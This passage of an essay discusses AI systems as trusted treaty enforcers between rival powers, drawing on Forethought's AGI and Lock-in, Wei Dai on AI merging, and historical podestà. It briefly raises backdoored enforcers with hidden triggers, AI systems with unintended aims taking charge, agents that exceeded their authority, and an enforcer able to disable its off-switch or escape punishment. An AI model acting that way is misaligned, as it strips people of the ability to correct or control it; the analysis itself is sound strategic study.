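The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has suggested that AI could end Thucydides traps, in which a declining power and a rising one drift into war. An enforcer that both sides trust would solve the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. Each side could then stop paying for an arms race and give up its forces in return for a guaranteed share.

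Leaders might not need to understand every detail of such a deal. By then, they may rely on AI systems to run their armies and economies, and those systems could negotiate the terms and explain why they are better than the alternative. Small agreements might also grow into large ones, since a party that is content with its share would rather make it permanent than leave it open to challenge.

All this is speculative, and Forethought warns that decision-makers may find the most promising mechanisms too strange or untested. The agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 give them good reason for caution.

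### Merging into one agent

Rivals' AI systems might go further and merge. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems with companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side hides information. A merged company avoids some of these problems but has to keep its managers and staff working in the owners' interests. Two AI systems could avoid that problem too by building a third system that pursues a weighted average of their aims, then transferring all their assets to it. They would have to verify the new system only once, during construction.

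Whether both systems would agree to merge depends on the formula their successor maximises. Suppose they have 100 units of resources between them, and the first system gains 1 point from each unit while the second gains 1.1. A successor that maximises the sum of their points gives all 100 units to the second system, so the first would refuse to merge. A successor that maximises the product of their gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution, gives each system 50 units. The systems therefore still have to agree on a formula before merging can enforce it.

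Dai thinks a society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that cannot merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a common aim, with a trusted third party checking the changes. Dai suspects this would stop short of a singleton, because once only two blocs remained, there would be no third party to check them.

A later post on the same idea, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, draws two uncomfortable conclusions for people. Systems that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on such laws to protect them too, as Robin Hanson had hoped they would. And an AI that people can shut down or alter might be unable to merge with one that they cannot, so a government that insisted on keeping an off-switch could get its AI excluded from the bargain.

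A joint enforcer changes less than a merger, because the parties keep their own aims and use their shares as they like. This may be essential for human communities, because believers who would accept half of the available land might never agree to have their faith averaged with someone else's.

### Why an enforcer might last for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same aims for at least millions of years. It suggests that groups with opposed values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it.

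An institution has an even chance of surviving a million years only if its yearly risk of failure is below about 1 in 1.4 million. Human institutions fail far more often than that, partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI system doesn't have to age, and it can keep copies of its mandate in many places. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that most of them are damaged is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%.

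An AI's aims can change as it learns, even if the original is stored perfectly. For important decisions, Forethought suggests running an untouched copy of the original and giving it only the information it needs. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. Systems that do routine work could return often to a well-tested state.

The argument assumes that developers will learn to give AI systems the aims they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. Forethought is more confident that the mandate can be stored than that developers will learn to do this or to prevent drift. It knows of no convincing objection to complete stability but cannot rule out every source of change. If developers keep building more capable systems without learning to control their aims, Forethought expects AI systems with unintended aims to end up in charge, which would be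 far worse for the rivals than losing a treaty.

The institution must also begin with uncontested military and economic dominance, which it could use to stop anyone from building a competitor. Forethought is most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, because an institution could halt technological progress to avoid surprises. Halting progress would not suit rivals who want to divide the stars, since they need better technology to reach them. They might also meet an alien civilisation stronger than their enforcer.

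### Capture

Forethought says a treaty-enforcing "world police" has never been feasible because whoever secretly controlled it would control everything that the treaty divides. If the police were strong enough to enforce treaties, capturing them would be the biggest prize in politics. Pisa had the same problem on a small scale. Its leading clan, the Visconti, controlled the podestà's office by 1199, and the city began to appoint outsiders only after a war in 1237.

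Forethought replies that capture may matter far less with an AI enforcer, because both sides would design its motives, which could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Nobody could bribe such a system or win it over through marriage. But one side could still sabotage it during construction, for example by planting a hidden trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. The engineers could use other software to look for triggers, but they would then have to be sure that nobody had tampered with that software either.

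Verification does not have to be perfect if the alternative is bad enough. In Forethought's example of 10,000 units, suppose one power fears that its rival has secretly captured the enforcer and will leave it with a single unit. If that power has logarithmic utility and even odds of winning a race, it should still accept an equal split as long as it puts the chance of capture below about 46%. A power with linear utility should accept a risk of at most about 10% if a race would destroy a tenth of the prize, and almost none if a race would destroy nothing.

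Genoa replaced its podestà every year, so a clan that corrupted one gained a few months of favour. A saboteur would have to corrupt a permanent AI enforcer only once, and the methods that keep its mandate intact would preserve the sabotage too. Replacing the AI regularly would limit the damage, but each replacement would give saboteurs a new opportunity.

The parties could instead build three systems with separate teams and require two of them to agree before any use of force. If a rival had an independent 5% chance of capturing each system, its chance of capturing at least two would be about 0.7%. The actual risk could be higher, because a spy who found a way into one project might well find a way into the others.

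### Cases the treaty does not mention

No treaty can list every dispute that will arise over thousands of years. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that nobody can now determine what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about new technologies, because they did not record enough of their views. An AI institution could preserve whole minds that understood the treaty's purpose and ask them about each new case. Before the treaty was signed, those minds could discuss difficult examples with the parties at length.

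Preserved minds could explain what each side meant, but the two sides may have meant different things. Minds that perfectly remembered Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists would still disagree about painless simulations. The treaty would need a rule for settling such disputes, such as dividing the disputed resources or, if they are indivisible, tossing a coin, since a strong enforcer could make the loser accept the result.

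The parties could also allow amendments by mutual consent. They could then correct a mistake that hurts both, but a party that benefits from a mistake would have no reason to fix it. A very cautious enforcer might avoid hard cases by banning whatever caused them. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions, as an extreme, an institution that halts progress in philosophy so that nobody reasons their way to new values. Communities that signed the treaty to pursue their own ideas of a good life might find such a ban worse than an occasional unfair ruling.

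### Freezing the balance of power at the signing

A permanent agreement favours whoever is strong when the parties sign it. In 1787 the small American states won equal votes in the Senate, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. Virginia then had about 12 times as many people as Delaware. California now has more than 60 times as many as Wyoming, but each still has two senators.

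The same Constitution required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. In 1865, after a civil war, Americans amended the text to abolish slavery throughout the country. An incorruptible enforcer with a mandate fixed in 1787 would have kept returning fugitives and suppressed any attempt to change the terms by force.

Future negotiators could shut out even more people. If the most powerful AI systems are loyal to individual leaders rather than to countries, those leaders could divide everything among themselves and leave their own citizens with nothing. If AI systems had also taken over the jobs of soldiers and workers, those people could not later resist by refusing to cooperate.

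*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders approve of, such as democratic votes or further moral reflection. The founders could also make it stable gradually, starting with rules that last a few decades and extending them only as they grow surer of their values. This would suit rivals who are unsure what they want, but any rival that grew stronger would have a chance to reopen the division.

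Forethought adds that a deal signed at nearly even odds would leave at least two systems, whereas a race could end with one autocrat whom nobody could escape. This is a strong reason to prefer an imperfect split to a race, but a weaker reason to make the split permanent.

### War before the enforcer is ready

The parties have to survive until the enforcer works. A government that expects to do badly under the treaty may prefer to fight while it still has its own army, and a set handover date gives it a deadline. AI raises the stakes of losing, but it also improves the tools for making a deal. If the stakes rise faster than the tools improve, the fear of being second could start a war before the enforcer is finished.

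Suppose two powers each have 10 units of strength, each transfers one unit at a time to the enforcer, and the larger force always wins.

| Units that each power has handed over | Strength each keeps | Strength of the enforcer | Whom the enforcer can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | Neither, but it can tip a fight between near-equals |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | Neither, but it can tip a more uneven fight |
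| 4 | 6 | 8 | Either power alone |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Either power alone, and it matches both together |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | Both powers together |

Because the steps are small, neither power gains much by holding back a single unit. But at the fourth step both become vulnerable to the enforcer at the same time, and a power that doubts the enforcer will want to stop before then. This resembles the moment in Walter's account of civil wars when a disarming side can no longer defend itself.

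A safeguard proposed in online discussions of merging AIs would remove part of the danger. The builders could program the new system so that, if one power fails to hand over its share, the system acts exactly as the other power would have acted alone. Neither would then lose by handing over its forces first, provided the program is what both believe it to be.

### An enforcer or a ruler

Rivals need a substitute for a common sovereign because they will not submit to one. If they build an enforcer that can defeat them all, they may have created a sovereign.

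An enforcer can still have narrower powers than a general ruler. If it were limited to one treaty, it would punish only the breaches listed there. It would not collect taxes, choose a religion or decide how anyone used their share, whereas a general ruler could make new rules on any subject. People who would never live under their rivals' government might accept a machine that only guarded the border between them.

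The limit is hard to keep even if the enforcer works as designed. To prevent a secret build-up, the enforcer has to know what everyone is building. According to Forethought's 2023 essay, a dominant institution might need enough surveillance to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. A treaty about resources could therefore require inspections of every laboratory and launch site. Unforeseen disputes would add to the enforcer's work, as they did for the High Representative in Bosnia.

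A more basic difficulty is that nobody could punish the enforcer for exceeding its mandate. Russia took part of Poland because no stronger power stood in the way, and at the sixth step in the table no stronger power would remain. Keeping the enforcer within its mandate would then depend entirely on how well it was originally designed. An off-switch that required both parties' agreement would help if the enforcer harmed them both and could not disable the switch. It would not help if the enforcer harmed one party and benefited the other. If either party could use the switch alone, a party planning to break the agreement could turn the enforcer off just beforehand.

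Genoa did not have to trust the podestà's character, because either clan could defeat him. Rivals could copy this by stopping the transfer at the third step, when the enforcer has 6 units and each rival has 7. They could overpower a faulty or captured enforcer, and it could still decide a fight between them. But they would have to keep arming and watching each other, as the Genoese clans did, and the enforcer could no longer protect the weaker rival once the other had grown to about twice the weaker one's strength.
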